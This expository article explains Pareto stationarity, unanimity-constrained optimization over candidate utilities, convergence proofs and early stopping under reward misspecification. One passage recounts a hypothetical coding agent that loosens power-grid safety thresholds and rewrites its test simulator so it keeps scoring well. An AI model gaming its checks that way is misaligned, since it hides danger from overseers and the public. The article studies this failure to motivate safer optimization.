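# Pareto stationarity: where an optimizer stops when every candidate utility must approve each move

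## Optimizing when the candidate utilities disagree

In multi-objective optimization, the branch of mathematics concerned with improving several quantities at once, a point is Pareto stationary when there is no direction in which a small enough step improves all of them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that training a network on several objectives at once generally ends at a Pareto stationary point.

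Pareto stationarity also matters when a designer does not know what an optimizer should optimize. Suppose the designer has several candidate utilities, which are functions that assign higher numbers to better outcomes, and any of them might be the correct one. A cautious policy is to let the optimizer make only changes that every candidate approves. Under this unanimity constraint, the optimizer improves things for a while and then halts. If it moves in small steps, it halts at a Pareto stationary point.

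### Why keep several candidates

The simple alternative is to choose the most plausible candidate and maximize it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. A utility company puts a coding agent in charge of the software that runs an energy grid, and scores it on how few outages occur and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It also rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. The agent now scores very well, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one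 code change accepted.

They also prove a general version. For a very capable agent with an objective fixed in advance, the information that a safe objective must contain grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover. It has to cover many because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest that the number of outcomes could be in the millions or billions. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. They relax this only partly, by letting similar outcomes share a value.

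The error in the objective can be very small. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four states. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Correct utility | Wrong utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
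| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two columns agree on three states out of four, and maximizing the wrong one causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that this is typical of finite worlds in which the correct utility rates no state as perfect. If training can leave even one state misjudged, it can accept a utility that, when maximized, drives the true value to its minimum. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so the tolerable error rate soon becomes tiny.

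Now suppose the designer has both columns and does not know which is right. Going from "only train 1 turns" to "both go straight" raises both utilities. Going on to the crash raises one from 0.9 to 1.0 and drops the other from 0.9 to zero, so a rule that needs both utilities to approve rules it out. Averaging the columns at even odds would also avoid the crash, since the crash would score 0.5 and going straight 0.9. But a designer who put more than 90% of the probability on the wrong column would choose the crash by averaging. Unanimity does not use the odds, so misplaced confidence cannot cause this move, but a candidate that almost nobody believes can still block a move. If the switches had been set for a crash at the start, the wrong utility would have blocked every way out.

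Objections can also arise late in optimization. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a content recommender whose true value is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. A cap on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention. The designers score the system on only the first two. As the optimizer runs, total value first rises, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if such a process settles at a final state, the attributes missing from the score end up at their lowest possible values. A candidate that counted all four attributes would approve the early steps and refuse the later ones, which is a reason to test every step, not just the first.

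*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives candidate utilities from the conditions under which the designer wrote the objective. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and tests it where there is no lava. A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so both remain possible. When the robot later meets lava, the two functions disagree, and a robot that plans cautiously over both goes around. The paper uses risk-averse planning over a probability distribution, which is less strict than giving every candidate a veto. An optimizer that does give each candidate a veto can still choose its candidates the same way, by keeping every utility that fits the evidence so far.

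If the correct utility is among the candidates, no accepted move lowers it, so the result is at least as good as the start by that measure, however capable the optimizer is. The same holds if the correct utility is a weighted sum of the candidates with no negative weights. Outside those cases the protection can fail. For example, if no candidate penalizes driving into lava, the robot can drive into it. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can patch any failure once it is known, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. A designer faces the same difficulty when listing candidate utilities.

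### The acceptance loop

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) made an early case against giving high-stakes systems a single complete ranking of outcomes. One alternative Eckersley considers is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The system then needs a way to act when its objectives conflict. Eckersley's options include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly preferable action, though Eckersley concedes that none is ideal. The unanimity constraint combines two of these options by having the system search for a move that every candidate approves and do nothing if there is none.

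As a procedure it is a loop:

1. Take the current point and record every candidate's utility there.
2. Propose a move to another point.
3. Compute every candidate's utility at the proposed point.
4. If all the candidates approve, move there. Otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat until no possible proposal would pass, then halt.

Strict approval requires a move to raise a candidate utility, while weak approval requires only that the move not lower it. An optimizer that uses weak approval must also require each move to raise at least one utility, or it could move forever between points that are equal under every candidate utility.

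We can try the loop on an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), in which a person holds two utilities at once over options numbered from 1 to 9. Option 2.8 scores 7.25 on the first utility and 1.79 on the second. Option 6.8 scores 9.47 and 3.05, so a loop that starts at 2.8 accepts it. Option 5.2 scores 9.10 and 8.88. From 6.8, the loop refuses 5.2 because the first utility would fall by 0.37, even though the second would gain 5.83. These figures don't show that the refusal is a mistake, because the two utilities need not be in comparable units and the person's choices do not reveal a common scale. Where the loop ends up also depends on the order of proposals. If it had received 5.2 first, it would have accepted that and then refused 6.8.

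Negotiation research uses a similar loop, with software agents instead of candidate utilities. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies a protocol from Klein and colleagues (2003) to assigning Wi-Fi channels. A mediator proposes a random contract, the agents vote to accept or reject it, and the mediator uses the votes to build the next one. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, even if an acceptable contract has not yet been proposed. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that keeps questioning the agents until it finds an outcome that no agent can improve on without making another worse off. The loop above follows the second pattern.

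### Two targets in a plane

A small example makes the loop easy to follow by hand. The possible outcomes are the points (x, y) of a plane, and there are two candidates. Candidate 1 wants the point to be close to the target a = (0, 0), and candidate 2 wants it close to b = (10, 0). Each has a loss, the squared distance to its target:

f1 = x² + y²

f2 = (x − 10)² + y²

Utility is minus the loss, so a candidate's utility rises exactly when its loss falls. The optimizer starts at (2, 6), where f1 = 4 + 36 = 40 and f2 = 64 + 36 = 100. Here is what happens to three proposals from there:

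| Proposed point | f1 (now 40) | f2 (now 100) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 29 | 89 | Accepted |
| (7, 3) | 58 | 18 | Rejected: candidate 1 loses |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 100 | Accepted under weak approval, rejected under strict |

The third proposal puts the optimizer on candidate 1's target and leaves it exactly as far from candidate 2's target as before. Whether that counts as unanimous approval depends on how "approve" is defined.

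A Pareto improvement is a change that lowers no candidate utility and raises at least one. The first and third proposals are Pareto improvements. A point is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement exists from it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such points. Chen and colleagues call this set the Pareto set and use "front" for the corresponding objective values, which can be called "the front in utility values" to avoid confusion. Two points are incomparable if each is better than the other under some candidate utility, as with (2, 6) and (7, 3).

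In this example the Pareto front is the straight segment from a to b. If a point is off the horizontal axis, moving it vertically onto the axis lowers both losses by y², so it is not optimal. A point on the axis to the left of a can move right to a, which brings it closer to both targets, and a point to the right of b can do the same by moving left to b. A point on the segment at distance t from a, with t between 0 and 10, is at distance 10 − t from b, so f1 = t² and f2 = (10 − t)². A Pareto improvement would need a different point at most t from a and at most 10 − t from b. Those two distances would add up to at most 10, which is the distance between the targets, and by the triangle inequality only the original point satisfies both bounds. So every point on the segment is Pareto optimal.

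### Choosing a direction

Most optimizers use gradients to propose points instead of choosing them at random. The gradient of a utility at a point is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction where the utility rises fastest. For a small step, the change in utility is approximately the dot product of the gradient and the step, which is the sum of their component-by-component products. At (2, 6), the gradient of candidate 1's utility is (−4, −12), which points straight at a, and the gradient of candidate 2's is (16, −12), which points straight at b.

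A small step raises a candidate's utility if its dot product with that candidate's gradient is positive, which means the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A direction that raises every candidate's utility is a common improving direction. At (2, 6) the two gradients are about 72 degrees apart, so the common improving directions fill a wedge about 108 degrees wide. They include straight down, directly toward a, and directly toward b. The optimizer therefore has many directions to choose from at the start, and the unanimity constraint doesn't favor any of them.

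Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, study a slightly looser test. They call a direction non-conflicting if its dot product with each gradient is zero or positive, with the signs set so that positive means improvement. This applies weak approval to the gradients alone, which can differ from weak approval of the step itself. For example, the step (3, −1) from (2, 6) passes candidate 1's test because its dot product with that candidate's gradient is exactly zero. But the step follows a tangent to candidate 1's circle, so it ends outside the circle at (5, 5), where f1 has risen from 40 to 50. A loop that checks the actual utilities would refuse this step. Gradient methods limit such increases by taking short steps.

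However the optimizer chooses its steps, it must stop once it reaches the segment between the targets, because any move from there raises the loss for at least one candidate. At t = 2 the losses are 4 and 64, and at t = 5 they are both 25. Both points have lower losses than the start for both candidates, but neither point is better than the other for both. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) objects to multi-objective methods in general on the grounds that keeping a whole front of options only defers the choice between values, because the system must still select a single policy from it when it acts. An optimizer running the acceptance loop does end up at a single point, but the unanimity constraint determines only when it stops, not at which t.

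## When no acceptable move is left

At the point (2, 0), on the segment between the two targets, candidate 1's gradient points left and candidate 2's points right, so any small step that raises one utility fails to raise the other. Two candidates can block each other only where their gradients point in opposite directions or one of the gradients is zero. With three or more candidates, the optimizer can be stuck even when no two gradients are opposite, so the stopping condition has to cover all the gradients together.

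### Gradients that cancel

Let g1, ..., gm be the gradients of the m candidate utilities at the current point, so that d is a common improving direction when every d · gi is positive. The convex hull of the gradients is the set of all their weighted averages,

λ1 g1 + λ2 g2 + ... + λm gm,

where the weights λ are zero or positive and add up to 1. For two gradients the hull is the line segment between their tips, and for three it is usually a filled triangle.

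A point is Pareto stationary if and only if the zero vector lies in this hull, which means that some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Hu and colleagues define Pareto stationarity by this condition. They work with losses instead of utilities, but reversing every gradient does not change whether zero is in the hull.

The proof has two halves. Suppose first that some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Taking the dot product with any direction d gives

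λ1 (d · g1) + ... + λm (d · gm) = 0.

If d improved every utility, all of these dot products would be positive. At least one weight is positive, so the sum would be positive too. That contradicts the equation, so no direction improves every utility.

Now suppose that zero is not in the hull. The hull then has a shortest vector v, and its length is positive. Let p be any vector in the hull. The hull contains the whole straight line from v to p, so going a small fraction s of the way from v toward p cannot produce a shorter vector than v:

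|v + s(p − v)|² ≥ |v|²

Expanding the left side, subtracting |v|² and dividing by s gives 2v · (p − v) + s|p − v|² ≥ 0. As s shrinks to zero, this becomes v · p ≥ |v|². Each gradient is in the hull, so v · gi ≥ |v|² > 0 for every i, and v is a common improving direction.

Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou prove the same inequality in *A Dynamic Gradient Approach to Pareto Optimization with Nonsmooth Convex Objective Functions* (2014), while also allowing constraints and losses with kinks. The equivalence is a version of Gordan's theorem of the alternative, a result in linear algebra. Morrison uses the theorem in *From Bocce to Positivity* (2013) for a problem about random vectors, discussed below.

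The condition is easy to check in the two-target example:

- At (2, 0) the gradients are (−4, 0) and (16, 0). Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give −3.2 + 3.2 = 0, so the point is stationary.
- At (2, 6) the gradients are (−4, −12) and (16, −12). Every weighted average has −12 as its second component, so none of them is zero. The shortest is v = (0, −12), again with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Its dot product with each gradient is 144, so moving straight down improves both utilities.

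Adding a third candidate with its target at (0, 10) stops an optimizer that starts at (2, 6) before its first step. The new candidate's gradient there is (−4, 8), and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 make the three gradients sum to zero. No two of the gradients point in opposite directions, so removing any one candidate would let the optimizer move.

For losses that are squared distances, each gradient is twice the vector from that candidate's target to the current point. The gradients therefore cancel exactly when the current point is a weighted average of the targets. The stationary points form a segment for two targets and a filled triangle for three. Gebken, Peitz and Dellnitz (2018), in *On the hierarchical structure of Pareto critical sets*, use such a triangle to introduce a more general result. They show that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the edge of the stationary set consists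 of points that are stationary for a smaller group of candidates. Each side of the triangle is the stationary segment for two of the three candidates.

The designer can also use the weights to find which candidates are responsible for a halt. If the gradients cancel with a weight of zero on some candidate, the designer could drop that candidate and the optimizer would still be stuck. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about convex hulls, if a set of candidates blocks every direction in n dimensions, then some n + 1 or fewer of them are enough to do so. A designer with a hundred candidates and two adjustable quantities can therefore trace any halt to at most three candidates.

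### Measuring how close the optimizer is to stopping

The length of the shortest vector in the hull, which Hu and colleagues write as γ, also measures progress. It is zero at stationary points and positive everywhere else. With a single utility, γ is the length of the gradient.

γ has a direct meaning in terms of the candidates. Suppose the optimizer moves at unit speed and looks for the direction in which the candidate that gains least still gains as much as possible. Attouch and Garrigos (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization*, give the answer as the direction of v. The rate of gain for that worst-placed candidate is then γ. It is at least γ because v · gi ≥ |v|² for every candidate. It cannot be more, because v is a weighted average of the gradients, and in any direction the smallest gain is no larger than the weighted average gain.

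At (2, 6), γ is 12. The step straight down to (2, 5) lowered both losses by 11 rather than 12 because the gradients shrink along the way. In the two-target example, γ is everywhere twice the distance to the segment, but in general it is not a distance, and it can be small on a nearly flat plateau far from any stationary point. Its size also depends on the units of the utilities, but Jiang (2026) proves in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* that multiplying the gradients by positive constants does not change which points are stationary.

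γ is a steadier stopping signal than v, the direction it comes from. Svaiter (2018), in *Hölder continuity of the steepest descent direction for multiobjective optimization*, shows that if the gradients change at a limited rate, so does γ, while v can change much more sharply. In Svaiter's example, with losses (r² + s²)/2 and r, v differs by 0.1 between two points only 0.01 apart, while γ differs by about 0.005.

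The condition came into machine learning from optimization theory and economics. Gebken and colleagues trace it to Kuhn and Tucker's work on constrained optimization. In the early 1970s, after discussions with the economist Gérard Debreu, the mathematician Stephen Smale studied the set of all points that satisfy the condition. Lovison, in *Singular Continuation* (2010), quotes Smale's aim of studying this set "as one uses freshman calculus to study the maximum of a single function". Svaiter credits Mukai with the first descent methods for several objectives, in 1980, and says that Fliege and Svaiter independently reinvented the steepest descent method in 2000. Machine learning researchers now call the method the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), after Désidéri's 2012 version.

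### Why the optimizer reaches a stationary point

An optimizer that follows gradients could in principle wander forever, or stall in a place where improvement is still possible. Hu and colleagues prove that two requirements on the step direction d are enough to prevent both:

1. d lies in the convex hull of the gradients.
2. d is non-conflicting, so no d · gi is negative.

Neither requirement is enough alone. An optimizer that never moves satisfies the second everywhere, since the zero vector conflicts with no gradient. The first rules this out because every vector in the hull has length at least γ. A method that draws new random weights at every step always satisfies the first requirement but can violate the second. At (5, 0), for example, the gradients are (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would move the optimizer toward candidate 1's target and lower candidate 2's utility, and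 the next draw might move it back. Hu and colleagues note that such a method cannot stop at a stationary point unless all the gradients are zero there.

The theorem also assumes that the losses are smooth and never negative. Let F be the sum of the candidates' losses, and let L be a limit on how fast the gradient of F changes per unit of distance. If every step is d multiplied by 1/L, then after T steps the smallest γ so far is at most

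√(2L F(start) / T).

The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Hu and colleagues note that this rate is the best possible in general, even for a single objective.

The proof is short. Since d is a weighted average of the gradients with weights λi,

d · (g1 + ... + gm) ≥ λ1 (d · g1) + ... + λm (d · gm) = d · d = |d|².

The inequality holds because no weight exceeds 1 and, by the second requirement, no dot product is negative. So the total loss F initially falls at a rate of at least |d|² along d. Over a step of length |d|/L, curvature cancels at most half of that decrease, so F falls by at least |d|²/(2L). Since |d| is at least γ, each step lowers F by at least γ²/(2L). F starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the values of γ² over the whole run add up to at most 2L F(start). After T steps, the smallest value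 of γ² is therefore at most 2L F(start)/T.

In the two-target example, F starts at 140 and L is 4, so the bound is √(1120/T). By this bound, getting γ below 0.1 could take about 112,000 steps. An optimizer that follows the shortest vector needs only seven, because each step halves its height above the segment. The bound is loose for easy cases like this one because it also covers much more awkward losses.

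The proof tracks only the total loss, so it does not rule out an overshoot like the one that took the step (3, −1) outside candidate 1's circle. For example, a full step from (2, 6) along candidate 2's gradient ends at (6, 3), where f1 has risen from 40 to 45. Hu and colleagues give a limit on the step size that prevents this when d strictly improves every utility. Here the limit is 0.1 instead of 0.25, and the shorter step ends at (3.6, 4.8) with losses of 36 and 64, which both candidates approve. Steps along the shortest vector v need no shortening, because every candidate's gain along v is at least |v|².

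The theorem also leaves open whether the optimizer's position settles. If a utility rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling, γ can approach zero while the optimizer drifts away indefinitely. Jiang excludes this by assuming that, from some stage of the run, the points where every candidate utility is at least as high as at the optimizer's current position form a bounded region. Any point the optimizer keeps returning to, ever more closely, is then stationary. Since γ may never be exactly zero, a practical optimizer has to stop when γ falls below a chosen tolerance, as Jiang's procedure does.

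The guarantee is that the optimizer ends at a Pareto stationary point, but it does not determine which one. At (2, 6), for instance, every vector in the hull meets both requirements, so the optimizer can use any of them. It can even change its method of choosing partway through. Hu and colleagues switched among several methods, at random in some runs and in rotation in others, and γ still went to zero. They warn that the resulting stationary points are usually incomparable, and present their experiments as checks on the theory, not as a ranking of methods.

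*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for a method that fine-tunes a language model on conflicting preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that the user specifies. The method converges to Pareto-critical points, another name for Pareto stationary points. That result alone does not determine how much helpfulness the model trades for harmlessness.

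### When stationary points are optimal

At a stationary point, no small step raises every utility to first order. A large jump might still raise them all, depending on the shape of the losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its ends. Squared distance to a target is strictly convex.

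A point is weakly Pareto optimal if no other point raises every candidate utility. At such a point, no proposal of any size would pass under strict approval. At a fully Pareto optimal point, no proposal would pass under weak approval either.

Every Pareto-optimal point is stationary when the optimizer can move in any direction, because otherwise a small step in some direction would improve every utility. The converse needs convexity. If the losses are convex, every stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal, and if they are strictly convex, it is Pareto optimal. Hu and colleagues credit this result to Mukai.

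Attouch and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex, no other point lowers all of them from their values at a stationary point. They do this by reducing the problem to a single objective, a weighted sum of the losses. At a stationary point the gradients cancel for some weights λ, so the weighted sum has zero gradient there. Because the weighted sum is convex, the point minimizes it. A point that lowered every loss would also lower the weighted sum, which is impossible. If the losses are strictly convex, so is the weighted sum, and it has only one minimizer. A Pareto improvement would be a different point with a weighted sum at least as low, so none exists.

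The gap between the two results appears when a candidate's loss does not depend on every coordinate. Suppose candidate 1's loss is x², which depends only on horizontal position, while candidate 2's loss is still (x − 10)² + y². At (0, 6) candidate 1's loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the point is stationary with all the weight on candidate 1. Moving down to (0, 0) would still cut candidate 2's loss from 136 to 100 without changing candidate 1's loss, but an optimizer that requires every loss to fall will not make that move. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls a direction that improves only some of the objectives a partial descent direction, and notes that such directions can remain at a stationary point.

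Such cases occur only when at least one weight is zero. If the losses are convex and their weighted gradients sum to zero with every weight positive, the point is fully Pareto optimal, even without strict convexity, because a Pareto improvement would lower the weighted sum of the losses, which is already at its minimum.

Convexity also speeds up convergence. Hu and colleagues show that if the losses are convex and every step lowers them all, some weighted sum of the losses approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T. The weights in that sum are averages of the ones used during the run, so nobody has to set them in advance. However, neural network losses are generally not convex in the network's parameters, so a stationary point may not be even weakly optimal.

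### How many candidates can agree

Adding the third target turned a line of stationary points into a region with an area, and in general adding candidates enlarges the stationary set. Lovison presents a theorem, from a line of work that Smale began, that for typical smooth utilities, m candidates in an n-dimensional space have a stationary set of dimension m − 1, as long as m is no larger than n. This set has no volume, so an optimizer that starts at a random point can almost certainly move. With more candidates than dimensions, the stationary set can have the full dimension n, and the optimizer may start inside it.

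A formula that J. G. Wendel found in 1962 shows how quickly this becomes likely. Suppose the N candidates' gradients at the starting point are random vectors in n dimensions. The chance that they have a common improving direction is

2^−(N−1) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + ... + C(N−1, n−1)],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the two conditions it needs. Reversing any selection of the gradients must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any n of them must be linearly independent with probability 1. The lengths of the gradients do not matter.

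Morrison derives the formula by counting patterns of "up" and "down". A move in any direction sends each of the N candidate utilities up or down, so 2^N patterns are conceivable. The directions perpendicular to a candidate's gradient form a flat boundary between "up" and "down" for that candidate. The N boundaries cut space into regions, each with its own pattern, so the number of patterns that occur equals the number of regions. Because reversing gradients doesn't change their statistical distribution, every pattern is equally likely to be among those that occur. The chance that some direction sends every candidate up is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^N.

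In a plane, N lines through one point make 2N regions, so three candidates have a common improving direction with probability 6/8. For higher dimensions, Morrison uses a formula for the number of regions from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Morrison became interested in the problem when all eight balls in a game of bocce landed to one side of the marker ball. If the throws are independent and equally likely to land on opposite sides of the marker, this has a 1 in 16 chance of happening, as does eight random candidates in a plane having a common improving direction.

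The formula also equals the chance of getting at most n − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, as *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out. That makes the halfway point easy to find, since it comes at N = 2n. For a decision with ten adjustable quantities (n = 10), the chances are:

| Number of candidates | Chance of a common improving direction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
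| 15 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.0005 |

The change gets sharper as the number of dimensions grows. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) places it in a window around N/n = 2 whose width shrinks like 1/√n. With 1,000 dimensions, the chance that an acceptable move exists is about 99% for 1,900 candidates and about 1.5% for 2,100.

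These figures describe a random starting point and are little help in predicting where the optimizer later stops. Two random gradients in a plane have a common improving direction with probability 1, but the optimizer in the two-target example still stops, because its steps take it to a point where the gradients are opposite. A neural network with billions of parameters and a handful of candidate utilities will almost always have an acceptable move at first. But Wendel's formula shows that there may be none even at the start when a designer keeps many candidate utilities for a decision with few adjustable parts.

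Real candidate utilities are also not random in the way the formula requires. They usually share some tendency, which makes a common improving direction more likely. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a theorem by Wagner and Welzl that Wendel's figure is the lowest possible chance of such a direction when the vectors are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. The chance equals that figure only if the distribution is balanced, so that every direction has an even chance of approval from each candidate. An imbalance can raise the chance a lot. With one adjustable quantity and ten candidates, all ten agree with probability 0.002 if each is equally likely to favor an increase or a decrease, and with probability 0.35 if each has a 0.9 probability of favoring an increase.

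Agreement is also certain when no gradient is zero and no two are more than 90 degrees apart. A small enough step along their sum then improves every utility, however many there are. Some measurements inside language models suggest that common values may be close to this case. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compares internal directions associated with different values in four models. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness are typically about 64 to 72 degrees apart, those for helpfulness and honesty about 80 to 84, and those for harmlessness and honesty close to 90. These are directions in the models' internal activity, not gradients of utilities, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a training step could serve all three values.

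How much the candidates agree can also depend on the conditions. If the designer keeps every utility that fits the evidence so far, as in the robot example with grass, dirt and lava, the candidates will tend to agree in familiar conditions. Thirty candidates may then approve nearly the same moves as one would, which would make the 3% in the table far too pessimistic. In unfamiliar conditions, the evidence no longer keeps them in agreement.

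Dependence can also make agreement harder. Kabluchko and Tarasov's version of the formula allows gradients to depend on each other, but not in a way that ties the sign of one to the sign of another. Competing goals often have such ties. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which describes a method for keeping language models safe during fine-tuning, reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety have a negative dot product in a large fraction of training steps. Two such gradients still share an improving direction unless they are exactly opposite, but when they are 170 degrees apart, the shared directions span only 10 degrees in the plane that contains them. Three gradients in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, have no common improving direction. If two candidates are exact opposites, adding dimensions or compatible candidates cannot create a direction that raises both.

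## What stopping costs, and when it comes too early

Even when the optimizer stops exactly where the unanimity constraint requires, the correct candidate's loss can still be large. Often only one candidate is correct, and the others have a veto only because nobody knows which one it is. Suppose the optimizer in the two-target example has halted at (2, 0) and candidate 2 is correct. Candidate 2's loss is still 64, and it could have been zero without candidate 1's veto.

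Other halts come too early, at points where some further move would have raised every candidate utility. They waste value whichever candidate is correct, and a better search can avoid many of them.

### The price of a correct stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much is lost by stopping correctly. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and collects rewards for its actions. The designer trains it on a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In this setting, it predicts that the true reward will rise at first and later fall as the agent gets better at earning the proxy.

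Karwowski and colleagues analyze policies geometrically. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. They represent it as a vector with one entry for each state-action pair. Each entry is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is also a vector with one entry for each pair, and a policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the two vectors. The vectors of all possible policies form a convex shape with flat faces.

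Two rewards are compared by the angle between them, after removing any component that adds the same amount to every policy's total. The designer does not know the true reward but assumes that it is within some angle θ of the proxy, where θ is less than 90 degrees. Every reward within that angle is a candidate, so there are infinitely many.

Even so, a single test can check a step against all of them. Let R be the proxy and let φ be the angle between R and the step. A candidate reward falls if its angle with the step is more than 90 degrees. The least favorable candidate tilts away from the step by the full θ, so its angle with the step is φ + θ. No candidate falls, therefore, if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

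cos φ ≥ sin θ.

The proxy reward that the step gains per unit of length is |R| cos φ, where |R| is the norm (the length) of R. Multiplying both sides by |R| gives the test:

(gain in proxy reward) / (length of step) ≥ |R| sin θ.

If a step fails the test, at least one candidate falls, so this is the unanimity constraint with weak approval. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the theorem and its corollary have it right.)

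Suppose θ is 30 degrees, so that sin θ is 0.5. A step passes if it gains at least half as much proxy reward as a step of the same length straight along the proxy. An agent that starts inside the shape moves straight along the proxy, and every candidate approves, until it reaches a face and has to slide along it. If the face runs at 50 degrees to the proxy, the agent still gains cos 50° = 0.64 of the full rate and can continue. If the next face runs at 70 degrees, the agent would gain only 0.34 of the full rate, so it must stop.

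Only a small minority of candidates veto going further at that point. If the shape is flat, the candidates spread up to 30 degrees on either side of the proxy, and only those tilted more than 20 degrees away from the face would fall if the optimizer continued. They make up a sixth of the range, and the rest, including the proxy, would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues make the same point about their method, which can give up true reward by stopping when most candidates would gain from going further.

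The stop is correct as long as the agent follows exact steepest ascent, which takes the available direction with the highest proxy gain per unit of length. If that direction fails the test, every other available direction fails too. Because the set of possible policies is convex, the direction toward any other policy is available, so no distant policy would raise every candidate utility either. The stopping point is therefore Pareto optimal. The agent stops there because every direction that would raise all the candidate utilities leads out of the set. The utilities' gradients do not cancel, since they all lie within θ of the proxy.

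To find out how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over, trees, and environments with random transitions between states. In each one they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to get ten proxies at different angles from it. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward eventually fell below its peak. Early stopping prevented every one of these falls, but it also gave up a lot of reward:

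| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with rewards at the end states | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two training methods, which gave similar results. In every type of environment, some runs lost nearly all the reward, while others ended with more than they would have without stopping. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

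In about four fifths of the data points the true reward never fell, so stopping early had no loss to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the cases where it did fall. By that estimate, stopping early lost more reward on average than it saved unless the fall exceeded about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The line explains only 23% of the variation.

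These averages are a poor guide when the fall would be a catastrophe, as in the power-grid example. Besides their theorem about very capable agents, Marklund and colleagues prove a result that supports holding back in such cases. However little information the designer can give about the true reward, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Their result depends on limiting the agent's capabilities, while early stopping limits how far it optimizes, but in both cases a crude objective is useful only up to a point.

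Early stopping also depends on a good value for θ. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the proxy or from expert judgments of the true reward. Readers objected on this point when the team presented the work on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. John Wentworth argued that real failures occur when a proxy stops being even roughly right in new conditions. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which was a reasonable proxy until it led people to farm snakes. A co-author replied that the paper's angle counts all states and actions equally, so two rewards can seem close in familiar behavior and still be far apart by this measure.

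Another reader worried that early stopping would halt the agent too soon to be useful. Suppose the proxy rewards a video-game character for moving right. A reward for falling into a pit would also rise at first, because moving right brings the character to the pit. If that reward is a candidate, the agent has to stop before the first obstacle. Someone replied that a bound on the angle can exclude such perverse rewards, but conceded that how to get the bound is a big open question.

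A designer can lose less reward to early stopping by gathering more information at the halt. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent requests a better proxy and a smaller θ whenever the test fails, then continues. They prove that if θ shrinks toward zero over repeated requests, the agent reaches the best policy for the true reward without ever lowering that reward. The proof assumes a source of ever more accurate proxies, such as expensive human evaluation.

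### Maximizing the worst case instead

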